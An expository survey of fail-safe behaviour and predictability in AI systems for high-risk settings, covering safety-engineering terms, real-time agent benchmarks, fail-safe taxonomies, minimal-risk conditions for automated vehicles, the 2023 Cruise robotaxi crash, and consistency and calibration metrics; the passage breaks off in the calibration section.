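# Fail-safe behaviour and predictability of AI systems in dynamic high-risk environments

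## Hazards, failures and learned systems: the background

An AI system is fail-safe when its failures cause little or no harm. It is predictable when people, or the system itself, can tell in advance what it will do and when it will go wrong. Engineers wanted both properties in railway signals, reactors and aircraft long before anyone wanted them in software that learns from data. They now matter for self-driving cars, programs that advise clinicians and language models that operate tools, because each may have to respond quickly to a situation its designers never considered.

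In an invented case, an AI assistant controls the insulin pump of a patient with diabetes who is asleep on a hospital ward at three in the morning. The glucose sensor shows a steep fall. If the fall is real and the pump keeps running, the patient may lose consciousness within the hour. If the reading is false, which can happen when a sleeper lies on the sensor, stopping the insulin will send glucose too high. Nobody recorded whether the patient ate dinner. The assistant can stop the pump, call a nurse or wait for another reading, but waiting is also risky because the pump keeps running.

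### Hazard, harm and risk

In the narrowest engineering usage, harm is injury to people. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) also counts damage to property and the environment. A hazard is a condition of the system in which an accident can happen. Christian Kästner's textbook chapter *Safety* gives the example of a delivery robot that is going too fast while its software fails to recognise pedestrians. That condition is hazardous even if the pavement is empty. On a hospital ward, the hazard is insulin flowing into a patient whose glucose is already low, and the harm is the seizure or coma that may follow.

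Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and engineers often rank hazards by multiplying the two. No system has zero risk. The National Academies consider a system safe when its risk is below a tolerable level, which engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to settle between them and which differs from one use to another. Koopman and Widen (2024) observe in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that carmakers tend to judge hazards one at a time, and that the main functional-safety standard does not explicitly require them to work out the net risk of the whole vehicle. A car with many individually acceptable risks could therefore still have an unacceptable total risk.

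### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard vocabulary for how systems go wrong. A fault causes an error, which may cause a failure.

Suppose a programmer forgot to convert between the two units in which glucose meters report. That omission is a fault, and it stays dormant as long as every meter on the ward uses the same unit. When a nurse connects a meter set to the other unit, the fault becomes active and the controller stores a number eighteen times too large. The wrong number is an error, which is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. It causes no failure if a correct reading overwrites it before the next dose. A failure occurs when the service the system delivers departs from correct service, in this case when the pump gives the wrong dose. The pump's failure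 is in turn a fault in the larger system of ward, staff and patient.

Timing belongs in this scheme as well as content. A correct dose that arrives an hour late is a failure too.

### Reliability and safety

Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions, while safety is the absence of accidents. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) illustrates the difference with the example of a pressure tank. Stronger walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure inside is higher and the damage is worse.

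Some made-up numbers show how far apart the two properties can drift. Let a thin-walled tank burst once in 100 years and injure one person each time: 0.01 injuries a year. Let a thick-walled tank burst once in 1,000 years and injure twenty: 0.02 injuries a year. The thick tank is ten times as reliable and twice as dangerous. Kästner's retelling adds a relief valve, which lets gas out before the pressure gets too high. If the valve sticks one time in fifty, the thin tank now injures 0.0002 people a year, with walls exactly as weak as before. The valve has a price, of course. It will sometimes open when it need not have, and every opening interrupts the supply of gas. (It also helps only if the gas goes somewhere harmless, a point that belongs with the discussion of safe states.)

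Accidents can also happen when every part is reliable. Leveson's example is the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during descent, which was expected. The software treated those signals as touchdown, as its requirements specified, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. By Leveson's definition, no component failed, because each met its requirements. Avižienis and colleagues measure failure against what a system is for rather than its written specification, so in their terms the loss is a failure caused by a faulty specification. The two accounts differ mostly in terminology, and on either one, a team that looks only for broken parts will miss accidents of this kind.

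### Environments that do not wait

An environment is dynamic when its state keeps changing while the system is still deciding what to do. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) contrasts this with the usual way of training language-model agents, in which the environment stands still until the model acts. Delay has consequences in a dynamic environment, just as an action does, whereas a paused environment is unaffected by how long the model thinks.

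It was hard to tell how much this matters for current models until researchers began running the same tasks with and without the pause. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that take both images and text, using them to steer an agent through simulated city streets among pedestrians and vehicles. In the most crowded setting, the agents reached their destination about equally often, 91.3% of the time when the world paused during thinking and 94.1% when it kept running. But when it kept running, the share of trips without any collision, hazard contact or traffic violation fell from 19.8% to 0.7%, and collisions rose from 3.3 to 40.7 per trip.

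The headline figure may overstate the risk, because about 84% of the collisions in the running world happened while the model was still computing, and real pedestrians would presumably walk round a hesitating robot more often than simulated ones did. Collisions during the agents' own moves are a better measure, and these roughly doubled, from 3.3 to 6.4. The prompts also differed between the two conditions, so the clock may not explain the whole change. The most instructive result came when Xu and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort above the default. The models chose slightly better moves but took much longer to choose them, so collisions during moves dipped from 6.4 to 5.9 while total collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0.

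Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, found the same trade-off in simple video games. GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, beat a fast decision model called Jev in five of six games when the games paused for it. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100, while Jev averaged 13.51. The penalty was smaller in a test cited in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), where GPT-6 Astra solved 23 of 54 dynamic tasks with the world paused and 17 in real time. The same work notes that designers rarely specify whether a robot should hold still, continue its last command or retreat while its model is processing.

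What counts as slow depends on how long the world allows. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, give this a precise form for automatic insulin delivery. They divide the possible states of patient and pump into a safe region, a hazardous region and a region between them, from which at least one available action still leads back to safety. Time to hazard is the interval between the moment a fault becomes active and the moment the hazard occurs:

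time to hazard = *t*(hazard) − *t*(fault)

Part of that interval passes before the alarm. The rest, *t*(hazard) − *t*(alarm), is the reaction time, which must be long enough to choose an action, carry it out and wait for it to work. With insulin the wait is long, because a dose already under the skin keeps acting after the pump stops. In simulations, Zhou and colleagues' alarm system had a 54% success rate in averting hazards.

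A car travelling at 50 km/h reaches a pedestrian 30 metres ahead in just over two seconds, and it must start braking before then to stop in time. A model that needs 19 seconds to respond, or even 5, cannot be the component that applies the brakes.

### Three roles

An AI system can be an adviser, a supervised operator or an unsupervised operator. An adviser gives information or a recommendation to a person, who then acts. A supervised operator acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. An unsupervised operator acts with nobody in a position to step in before harm occurs. Driving has a formal scale of automation. According to the National Academies' summary, a Level 2 car steers and controls its speed but the driver must stay engaged, while a Level 4 car needs no human intervention within set conditions.

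The effect of a failure depends on the system's role. If the insulin assistant only advises, a wrong dose appears on a screen and must pass through a nurse to reach the patient. The nurse may catch the error, but this is not guaranteed. Kästner's example of harm by this route is medical software that suggests an unsafe radiation treatment to a physician. If the assistant runs the pump under supervision, the wrong dose starts flowing at once, and the nurse has to notice and intervene within the reaction time. With no supervisor, the system has to detect the problem itself and have something safer to switch to.

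The same model can fill any of the three roles, depending on the deployment. Its role can also change without anyone deciding to change it. For example, if a hazard develops in three seconds and the supervisor needs ten seconds to understand the situation, the system is effectively unsupervised for that hazard.

### Why learned components are difficult

In classical safety engineering, engineers specify what a component must do, build it, and check it against the specification. They cannot fully specify what a learned component must do, which is usually why they chose to use learning. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives the example of the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road". To complete this specification, engineers would have to define what counts as a pedestrian, how distant or hidden the person may be, and how many missed detections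 in a row the car can tolerate. The training data define most of these details implicitly.

Burton writes the ideal requirement as a contract. For every input *i* that meets the stated assumptions *A*, the output of the system *M* must satisfy the guarantee *G*:

*A(i)* ⇒ *G(i, M(i))*

Nobody can prove that the guarantee holds for every image a street can produce, so engineers settle for a probabilistic version, in which it must hold for at least an agreed fraction of the inputs that meet the assumptions. The fraction achieved depends on how often each kind of input occurs in operation, which is never fully known for a task like driving.

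Because the behaviour comes from data, it is also statistical. The National Academies note that a 5% error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition test, while the most critical conventional software must have a failure rate below one in a billion. The comparison is loose, since the first rate is per image and the second is normally per hour of operation, and image recognition keeps improving, but the difference is too large to be explained by the units. A learned model also cannot be trusted on inputs that its training data did not cover, and it is hard to tell which inputs those are.

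The last difficulty is that harm can occur even when nothing has failed. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), engineers revising the main automotive safety standard between 2016 and 2018 realised that a vehicle could violate its safety goals without a failure in any of its systems, and that a standard about failures did not address this. They called the problem functional insufficiency, a term that covers both gaps in the specification and limits in what the technology can do. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives an example of each: a cruise controller whose incomplete specification lets it follow the car in front too closely, and a lane-change system whose front radar has too short a range.

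An insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition activates it. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus. Its sensors detected both halves of the bus, but its tracking software followed the front half and disregarded the back half, which the car then hit. This could be classed as a limit of the tracker or as a gap in the specification, which may not have covered articulated buses. Burton shows that in either case the sequence resembles the older chain, with the insufficiency in place of the fault. An unusual input activates the insufficiency, the model's output is wrong, and the system does something unsafe if no later check compensates. Time to hazard then starts at the triggering condition.

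Users of assistants built on language models write part of the specification themselves when they give instructions. Xing and Lin (2025) point out in *Looking Forward* that these instructions are often incomplete or contradictory, so an agent can follow the wording but miss what the person meant. In a long task, a small early misreading can grow through the later steps without the user noticing.

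One response to these problems is to improve the model and measure the improvement on benchmarks. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) accept that this is necessary but deny that it establishes safety, because a benchmark score is a property of a component. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence for the new airliner, but the airliner's version differed in ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed. Even when a large general-purpose model makes up nearly the whole system, testing the model may not come close to testing the system. In the street simulations, letting the simulation clock run changed which model had the fewest collisions, even though the models and routes were the same.

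### The operational design domain

If nobody can show that a system is safe everywhere, its designers can at least state the specific conditions they designed it for. These conditions are called the operational design domain. For an automated car, they might be daytime driving on dry freeways.

A system can leave its stated domain unless something keeps it there. In older technology a person did this, as when a pilot declines to fly into a storm. Koopman and Widen argue that an unsupervised system must itself refuse to start outside its domain and respond acceptably when an unforeseen event pushes it out at short notice. Relying on a supervisor can also fail. They describe at least 14 crashes into emergency vehicles, with 15 injuries and one death, by cars with a driving-automation feature. The feature did not enforce its domain or do enough to keep drivers attentive.

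In another invented example, the insulin assistant's domain might be limited to adults with type 1 diabetes on one ward, with a sensor reading less than ten minutes old, no steroid treatment and a nurse within call. This is harder to enforce than the car's domain. A camera can detect rain, but if a doctor gives steroids, which raise blood glucose, in the emergency department and nobody enters the dose in the record, the assistant is working outside its domain while every condition it can check appears to hold.

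## What counts as failing safely

A car that leaves its operational design domain, or loses a sensor while inside it, has to respond in some way. Engineers have several terms for what a system does after a failure, most of them beginning with "fail". People use these terms loosely, but the differences between them matter most for systems that cannot simply switch off.

### Fail-safe, fail-operational and their relatives

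Many publications on automated vehicles use these terms without defining them. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, reviewed the definitions that do exist, found that some contradict others, and proposed a new set built on four questions. Does the system have a fault? Is it still in a safe state, which they define as one in which it poses no unreasonable risk? Does it still provide its function? If so, does it perform as well as a fault-free system should? They combine the questions about safety and function into one quantity, *o*, for each combination of faults *f*:

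- *o(f)* = 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function
- *o(f)* = 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer provides its function
- *o(f)* = −1 otherwise

A system is fail-unsafe when *o(f)* is −1. It is fail-safe when *o(f)* is 0, because it gives up its function and moves to a defined condition in which it stays safe. When *o(f)* is 1, the system is fail-operational if its performance is undiminished and fail-degraded if it has dropped. A combustion engine in limp-home mode is fail-degraded because the driver can finish the trip, but at reduced speed. Graceful degradation is a looser term for the same idea, that a system should lose performance in steps and keep working.

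Other engineers use fail-operational more broadly. Stolte and colleagues quote the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, who applies it to any system that still provides minimal service after a failure, so the limping engine would qualify. The broader sense is enough for deciding whether a system may stop at all.

A fail-silent component stops producing output once it has failed. This is often better for the rest of the system, because a wrong reading from a broken sensor can do more damage than no reading, provided something else detects the silence and has a substitute. Stolte and colleagues leave the term out of their scheme. They regard silence as one more defined condition and point out that when a component normally transmits all the time, its sudden silence also carries information. The term "fail-secure" comes from locks and computer security. A fail-secure system denies access when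 it fails, which protects property or data but may not protect people.

Which label fits depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car in which two electric motors turn the steering rack and no mechanical column connects the rack to the steering wheel. If motor A develops a fault and responds as designed by exerting no torque, it has failed safe. If motor B can supply all the torque the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If motor B can supply less than that but still enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If it cannot supply even that much, the steering is fail-unsafe, even though motor A failed safe.

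A label also holds only for the faults that somebody considered. Automotive engineers regularly assume one fault at a time, and a label given on that assumption does not cover two faults at once. A label given to the whole system is invalid if the design does not cover even one of the faults that can occur alone.

### A signal, a lock, an aircraft and a ventilator

In a traditional railway signalling circuit, a weak current runs through the rails and holds a relay closed, which allows the signal to show green. When a train enters the section, its wheels short the circuit, the relay opens and the signal turns red. The most common failures, such as a power cut or a broken wire, also open the relay and turn the signal red. The circuit is therefore fail-safe for loss of current, but it is fail-unsafe for a stray wire that feeds current to the relay from somewhere else, because the signal will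 then show green with a train on the line. A signal whose lamp has burnt out gives no indication, and it is safe only because drivers learn to treat a dark signal as red.

Some electric door locks need current to stay locked, so a power cut unlocks them. They are fail-safe for people inside, who can get out in a fire. Fail-secure locks need current to unlock, so they stay shut in a power cut, which suits a store of dangerous drugs. Choosing the right lock requires deciding whose harm counts. Many buildings avoid the choice with a door that stays locked from outside but can always be opened from within by a mechanical handle. A locked psychiatric ward cannot use that solution, because the people inside may be at risk whether they leave or stay.

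An aircraft in flight cannot stop. Its nearest safe state is on the ground, perhaps an hour away, and its flight controls must keep working until it lands. An individual engine can fail safe, because the crew can shut it down if it catches fire. A twin-engined aircraft is then fail-degraded, meaning that it flies on with less thrust.

The ventilator is the hardest of the four cases. Many ventilators have a valve that opens to room air when the machine stops. This is a sound fail-safe for a patient who can still breathe a little, but a paralysed patient will die within minutes unless the machine keeps running or a nurse arrives with a hand-squeezed bag. Kopetz, again as Stolte and colleagues report, observes that a safe state is a condition of the thing being controlled, not of the computer that controls it. By that definition, a ventilator that shuts down and sounds its alarm correctly has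 still not reached a safe state if the patient cannot breathe.

### The safe state as a set

Stolte and colleagues define a safe state without specifying how a system reaches it or how long it can stay there. Standard ideas from control theory can describe both.

Let *x* be the state of the system together with its surroundings, and let *A* be the set of states in which the risk is acceptable. After a fault *f*, the system has only some of its actions left. Call these *U(f)*. The safe set *S(f)* is a part of *A* that the system can stay inside: from every state in *S(f)*, some action in *U(f)* keeps it in *S(f)*, whatever the surroundings do within the designers' assumptions. Doing nothing counts as an action, and staying can mean staying until help arrives. Let *T* be the time available before the hazard occurs or a backup runs out. The system can fail safely from where it is now if some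 sequence of actions from *U(f)* achieves the following:

*x(t)* ∈ *S(f)* for some *t* ≤ *T*, and *x(s)* ∈ *A* for every *s* from 0 to *t*

The second half of the condition rules out a plan that reaches a safe place by an unacceptably dangerous route.

A short delay can put every safe state out of reach, as an invented example shows. An automated car is travelling on a motorway at night at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when its main power supply fails. A backup battery will run the steering and brakes for another 20 seconds. The backup brakes can slow the car by 3 metres per second every second, so a full stop takes 10 seconds and 150 metres. The hard shoulder beside the car ends in 200 metres, at a bridge, and resumes 600 metres ahead of the car. Ignoring the time needed to steer across, the car can stop on the near shoulder if it starts braking at once. If the software takes two seconds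 to decide, only 140 metres of shoulder remain, which is too short. The far shoulder is out of reach in either case, because getting there and stopping takes 25 seconds, longer than the battery lasts. The car can still stop in its lane, but an unlit car in a motorway lane is outside *S(f)*.

The requirement to remain safe matters just as much. Stopping the insulin pump protects a patient whose glucose is falling, but somebody with type 1 diabetes cannot go without insulin all night, so "pump off" belongs to the safe set only if a nurse will come within the next hour or so. Safety also depends on the surroundings, since opening the pressure tank's relief valve is safe in an empty field but may not be in a crowded boiler room. Kröger and Brettin (2026) note in *Automated vehicles* that a car's stop on the shoulder can likewise become unsafe as the traffic changes.

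### "When in doubt, stop"

Many people's first answer to the problem of safe failure is that an uncertain machine should stop. Written out as an argument, this has four premises:

1. A stop is always available.
2. Stopping is low-risk.
3. The system knows when it is in doubt.
4. The system knows its own situation well enough to stop well.

If all four are true, a system that stops whenever it is in doubt will fail safely. This argument has considerable support for road vehicles. A stationary car has no kinetic energy to injure anyone. Kröger and Brettin examined five possible causes of breakdown in brainstorming sessions with up to eight specialists, and in most of the cases they considered, the car could stop itself safely. This finding is based on expert judgement rather than measurement, but it fits ordinary experience.

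Aircraft and ventilators show that a stop is not always available. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can also happen on a normal road. An automated car reaches roadworks outside its design domain and calls a remote driver, who steers it through. Halfway along, the radio link degrades. The remote driver can no longer control the car, and the automated system is not designed for these conditions, so neither can carry out a proper stop. The car might hit a construction worker, or brake at full force with another vehicle close behind. Brettin and colleagues propose letting the car drive only where a dedicated onboard system can still bring it to an adequate stop. The car could then enter the roadworks only if such a stop were available, which seems the right requirement.

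Whether stopping is low-risk depends on where and how the car stops. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) examines what happens if a remotely driven car simply brakes when its connection drops. In simulation, there was a non-negligible probability that the vehicle behind would hit it. The simulation was only a plausibility check, and the result depends on its assumptions about braking force and following drivers' reaction times. But it is enough to show that braking in a straight line needs its own safety argument. The paper also treats a fallback that cannot handle foreseeable traffic as a gap in the specification, and therefore a functional insufficiency.

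Once the car has stopped, the main danger is the difference in speed between it and the traffic. Kröger and Brettin therefore regard a motorway lane as a bad place to stop, the hard shoulder as usually the least risky, and a town street as less critical than a motorway. But they conclude that a remote operator may sometimes have to choose between leaving the car where it is and moving it at a serious risk of causing harm, both of which are unacceptable.

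Time matters as well as place. Kröger and Brettin cite earlier work that judges stopped conditions by how often cars resort to them, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves the situation. These factors fit into a simple expression for the risk per year:

risk = *n* × (*m* + *h* × *d*)

Here *n* is the number of stops a year, *m* is the risk of the manoeuvre, *h* is the risk per minute while the car is stopped and *d* is the number of minutes until the car is gone. As a made-up example, if each minute carries 1 unit of risk on the shoulder and 10 in a live lane, a car that stands in the lane for 5 minutes accumulates 50 units, and a car that waits 3 hours on the shoulder accumulates 180. A company's recovery trucks are therefore part of its fail-safe design, because the time a car waits can matter more than where it stops. The expression treats each stop as separate, but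 stopped cars can affect each other. When a power cut in San Francisco led many robotaxis to stop at once, some of them blocked others.

A rule to stop when uncertain does not help when a system is confidently wrong. Making the system uncertain more often is not enough either, because every unnecessary stop adds to *n*.

The last premise is the easiest to overlook. A car needs very little information to brake in a straight line, but to pull over it has to detect where the kerb is, whether a cyclist is alongside and whether anything is under its wheels. Reaching a better stopping place usually requires more perception, and the perception system may be what has just failed.

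### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, one of them ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. Parts of the investigators' technical report are redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume that it shows the company in the best possible light.

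The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which had no passengers or safety driver.

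| Time from impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | about 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
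| 0 s | The front bumper hits her, and the software registers a side impact | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her | braking |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops | 0 mph |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode | slowing |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet | 0 mph |

The car was able to stop in its lane and did so, but only for about a twentieth of a second. Had it stayed there, the two collisions would still have injured the woman, but the car would not have dragged her. The crash is therefore poor evidence against stopping. The extra harm came when the car tried to pull over to the side of the road, which would have been reasonable after a minor side impact.

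The assumption that a system can detect its own uncertainty failed twice. Before the impact, the software predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they might collide. According to the investigators, braking at −0.78 seconds would have avoided contact completely. As she fell towards the car, the software tracked her only intermittently, last classified her correctly at −0.3 seconds, and then braked for an unidentified object. There were good grounds for doubt at that moment, because a person had been a few feet away, the tracker had lost her, and the car had hit something. The car still moved off once the software had registered a side impact.

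The premise that the system knows its own situation failed completely. The car's body hid much of the area near the bumper from its lidar, which maps surroundings with laser pulses. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified or tracked them. An error in the car's map also contributed to the decision to move. A much cruder signal cut the manoeuvre short. Her body resisted the motion, a front wheel spun, and the car entered a degraded mode that slowed it to a halt. Without that, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. The software had still not recognised that someone was underneath.

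Koopman concludes that a car should not move after a detected collision until someone has checked the scene. Cruise's remote staff connected within 5 seconds of the impact, but the pullover was already under way. Waiting blocks traffic, and Koopman suggests that public anger about stranded robotaxis may have pushed designers towards clearing the lane quickly. On a street with a 25 mph limit, blocking traffic for a few seconds does little harm compared with the risk of dragging someone. A car hit on a railway crossing should probably move, though, so even "stay put after a collision" cannot be an unconditional rule.

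The investigators identified no hardware or software failure. Under the definitions of Stolte and colleagues, the robotaxi therefore had no fault, and none of the fail- labels would apply to it. Stolte and colleagues assume that a fault-free system can always maintain a safe state, and they explicitly assume an adequate specification and full consideration of the technology's limits. The Cruise car met neither of the last two conditions. A manufacturer could show that its vehicle is fail-safe for every listed fault and still build one that behaves as the Cruise car did.

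### From minimal to mitigated risk

The pullover was an attempt to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. The term comes from J3016, the engineering society SAE International's document defining the levels of driving automation. It refers to a "stable, stopped condition" to which a person or the automated system may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A minimal risk manoeuvre is the movement that brings the vehicle to that condition.

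The definition is flexible because the right response depends on the situation. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might stop where it is.

Critics object that the term "minimal risk condition" suggests more than its definition guarantees. Koopman points out that the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense, and that J3016 excludes safety from its scope. Standards writers also disagree about whether a minimal risk condition is a safe state. According to Stolte and colleagues, a draft of the standard on functional insufficiencies equated the two, while a technical report on automated driving kept them apart. Stolte and colleagues agree with the technical report, because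 a car can reach the least risky state available to it and still pose more risk than anyone would accept. In terms of the safe set, a minimal risk condition is the best state the car can reach, whether or not that state lies in *S(f)*.

In an essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, proposed fixing the term by splitting it in two. The attainable condition is the best that the automated system can achieve given its own limitations and damage. The expected condition is what a working system should achieve, given only the state of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. At a minimum, the expected condition requires the vehicle to stop outside an active travel lane unless the environment or some part of the vehicle other than the automated driving system prevents it.

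In Smith's examples, stopping in the lane meets the expectation if the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, where no driver could reach the shoulder, or if a blizzard makes a narrow road impassable. But if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, and the car stops in its lane because it can no longer detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear, the automated system has failed. Although stopping there may still be right, under the floor the manufacturer could not count it as a success.

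Smith argues that the definition of Level 4 becomes circular without a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. A Level 3 system drives itself but relies on a person to take over when it asks, whereas a Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without help. If that condition is whatever state the system can reach, then any system that can stop at all is Level 4, and no system is left at Level 3. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith applies this argument to robotaxis that wait in a live lane for remote help where a human driver would not, and says that such a system arguably belongs at Level 3.

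Smith concedes that it is difficult to decide where the automated system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins, for instance whether a brake actuator belongs to one or the other. The Cruise crash raises another difficulty. The robotaxi was moving to leave the travel lane, as the floor describes. A person under the wheels would presumably count as an environment that prevents this, so the floor, read properly, called for staying put. But the car would have had to detect her. A floor gives regulators a way to judge the result, but it does not provide the perception needed to achieve it. It could even do harm if designers treated leaving the lane as the goal in all circumstances.

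The United Nations has since adopted the term "mitigated risk condition", a change that Smith had expected and called unfortunate. In June 2026 its forum for vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. One of the legal instruments, Regulation No. 185, is still a draft during a six-month period for objections that began on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). "Mitigated" is more accurate because it does not suggest that no better outcome was possible. However, the new condition is also easier to satisfy, because a car that brakes from motorway speed and stops in the middle lane has mitigated some risk.

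The drafting papers suggest a loose requirement for where a vehicle must stop. According to a proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules set out when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition but not the process or the end state. The proposal expects the vehicle to be fully stopped with the parking brake on, and its examples of possible end states range from the nearest parking spot to a stop in the lane. This is far from Smith's minimum. A separate proposal, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), is stricter about intent. It requires a vehicle that has left its design domain to aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not the feature relies on a human fallback.

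A requirement to aim for a safe location is hard to enforce without a definition of an unsafe one. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April comment on the draft reporting rules, notes that the regulation does not define "unsafe stop location". Under the April draft, a manufacturer had to report a vehicle that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed one, but not a vehicle that reached it in a dangerous place. Negotiators amended the fallback requirements again before the final version in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), so the comment may not describe the adopted text.

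## What it means for an AI system to be predictable

A driver following a faulty robotaxi needs to know where it will stop. Knowing only that it will reach a mitigated risk condition is little help, because that could mean stopping in a parking spot or in the middle lane. Similarly, the nurse who supervises the insulin assistant needs to know what doses to expect from it. Both need the system to be predictable, a word people use in at least three senses.

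### Three senses of the word

A system is consistent if it always does the same thing under the same conditions. People can anticipate a system if they can tell beforehand what it will do. Its failures are forecastable if a person, the system itself or a separate program can estimate how likely the system is to fail at a particular task. These properties often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

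If the insulin assistant contains no randomness, identical readings always produce an identical dose, so it is perfectly consistent. But if the dose doubles when the glucose reading rises from 8.1 to 8.2, for reasons that lie somewhere in millions of learned parameters, the nurse will not anticipate the change. Consistency also guarantees less on a ward than in testing, because a patient almost never returns to exactly the same state.

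Suppose the assistant words its alerts differently every night and checks the sensor and the medication record in no fixed order, but always calls the nurse when the two disagree. The nurse can still predict the behaviour that matters, even though the assistant's steps vary. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, makes this point about generative models in general. People often use these models to get text they could not have written themselves, so it makes more sense to predict whether the output will be correct or safe than to predict its wording.

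Failures can be predictable even when behaviour is partly random. A self-driving car might brake too late on half of all foggy mornings but never in clear weather. Its behaviour in fog is inconsistent, but anyone who knows this pattern and the day's weather can still state the risk.

The reverse case is an assistant that recommends "no change" in dose for every patient. It is completely consistent and everyone can anticipate its advice, but to predict when that advice will be wrong, someone has to work out what dose each patient needs, which is what the assistant was supposed to do.

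A system can also be predictable in all three senses and still be useless. One that always fails is consistent, easy to anticipate and easy to forecast. That is better than failing half the time without warning, because nobody would deploy a system that always fails.

### Two assistants with the same success rate

Two assistants can each succeed 90% of the time but differ in how predictably they fail. A steady one always fails on the same tenth of tasks and succeeds on the rest, while an erratic one has a 10% chance of failing on any given task. An ordinary benchmark would give them the same score.

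*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates such cases with a measure called outcome consistency. The system attempts each task several times, and *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. The task's score is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the attempts all succeed or all fail and 0 if they split evenly. The system's score is the average over all tasks. The steady assistant scores 1 because its *p* is always 1 or 0. The erratic assistant has a *p* of 0.9 on every task, so it scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64.

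A supervisor has different options with each assistant. If testing shows that the steady assistant fails only with patients on dialysis, the hospital can send those patients to a nurse and let the assistant handle the rest without error. Asking the steady assistant again, or asking a second copy of it, would only produce the same mistake. The failures are also correlated across copies, so until somebody finds the pattern, a hundred wards running the assistant will all make the same mistake with the same kind of patient.

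A list of difficult patients would not help with the erratic assistant, because it may get a case wrong today that it handled correctly yesterday. But if its errors are independent, a majority vote of three runs is right 97.2% of the time, and a vote of five 99.1%. The vote has to take place before the system acts, since a supervisor cannot choose among five doses of insulin that a pump has already delivered. The erratic assistant is therefore easier to use as an adviser, and the steady one as an operator with a carefully defined operational design domain.

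### Scoring a system's own forecasts

A supervisor could cope with either assistant if it warned of its failures. Suppose the assistant outputs, for each task *i*, a probability *c*ᵢ that it has succeeded, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. Researchers judge these probabilities in three ways.

Calibration compares stated confidence with actual success. If a system is right on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80%, it is well calibrated at that level. Princeton's *Methodology*, a companion page to the work of Rabanser and colleagues, sorts the tasks into ten equal bins by confidence. For each bin *b*, containing *n*_b of the *N* tasks, it takes the gap between the mean confidence *c̄*_b and the success rate *ȳ*_b:

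calibration = 1 − Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |*ȳ*_b − *c̄*_b|

Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success received the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The Brier score covers both properties in one number. Its usual form is an average squared error, so lower is better, but Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1:

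Brier score = 1 − (1/*N*) × Σ (*c*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

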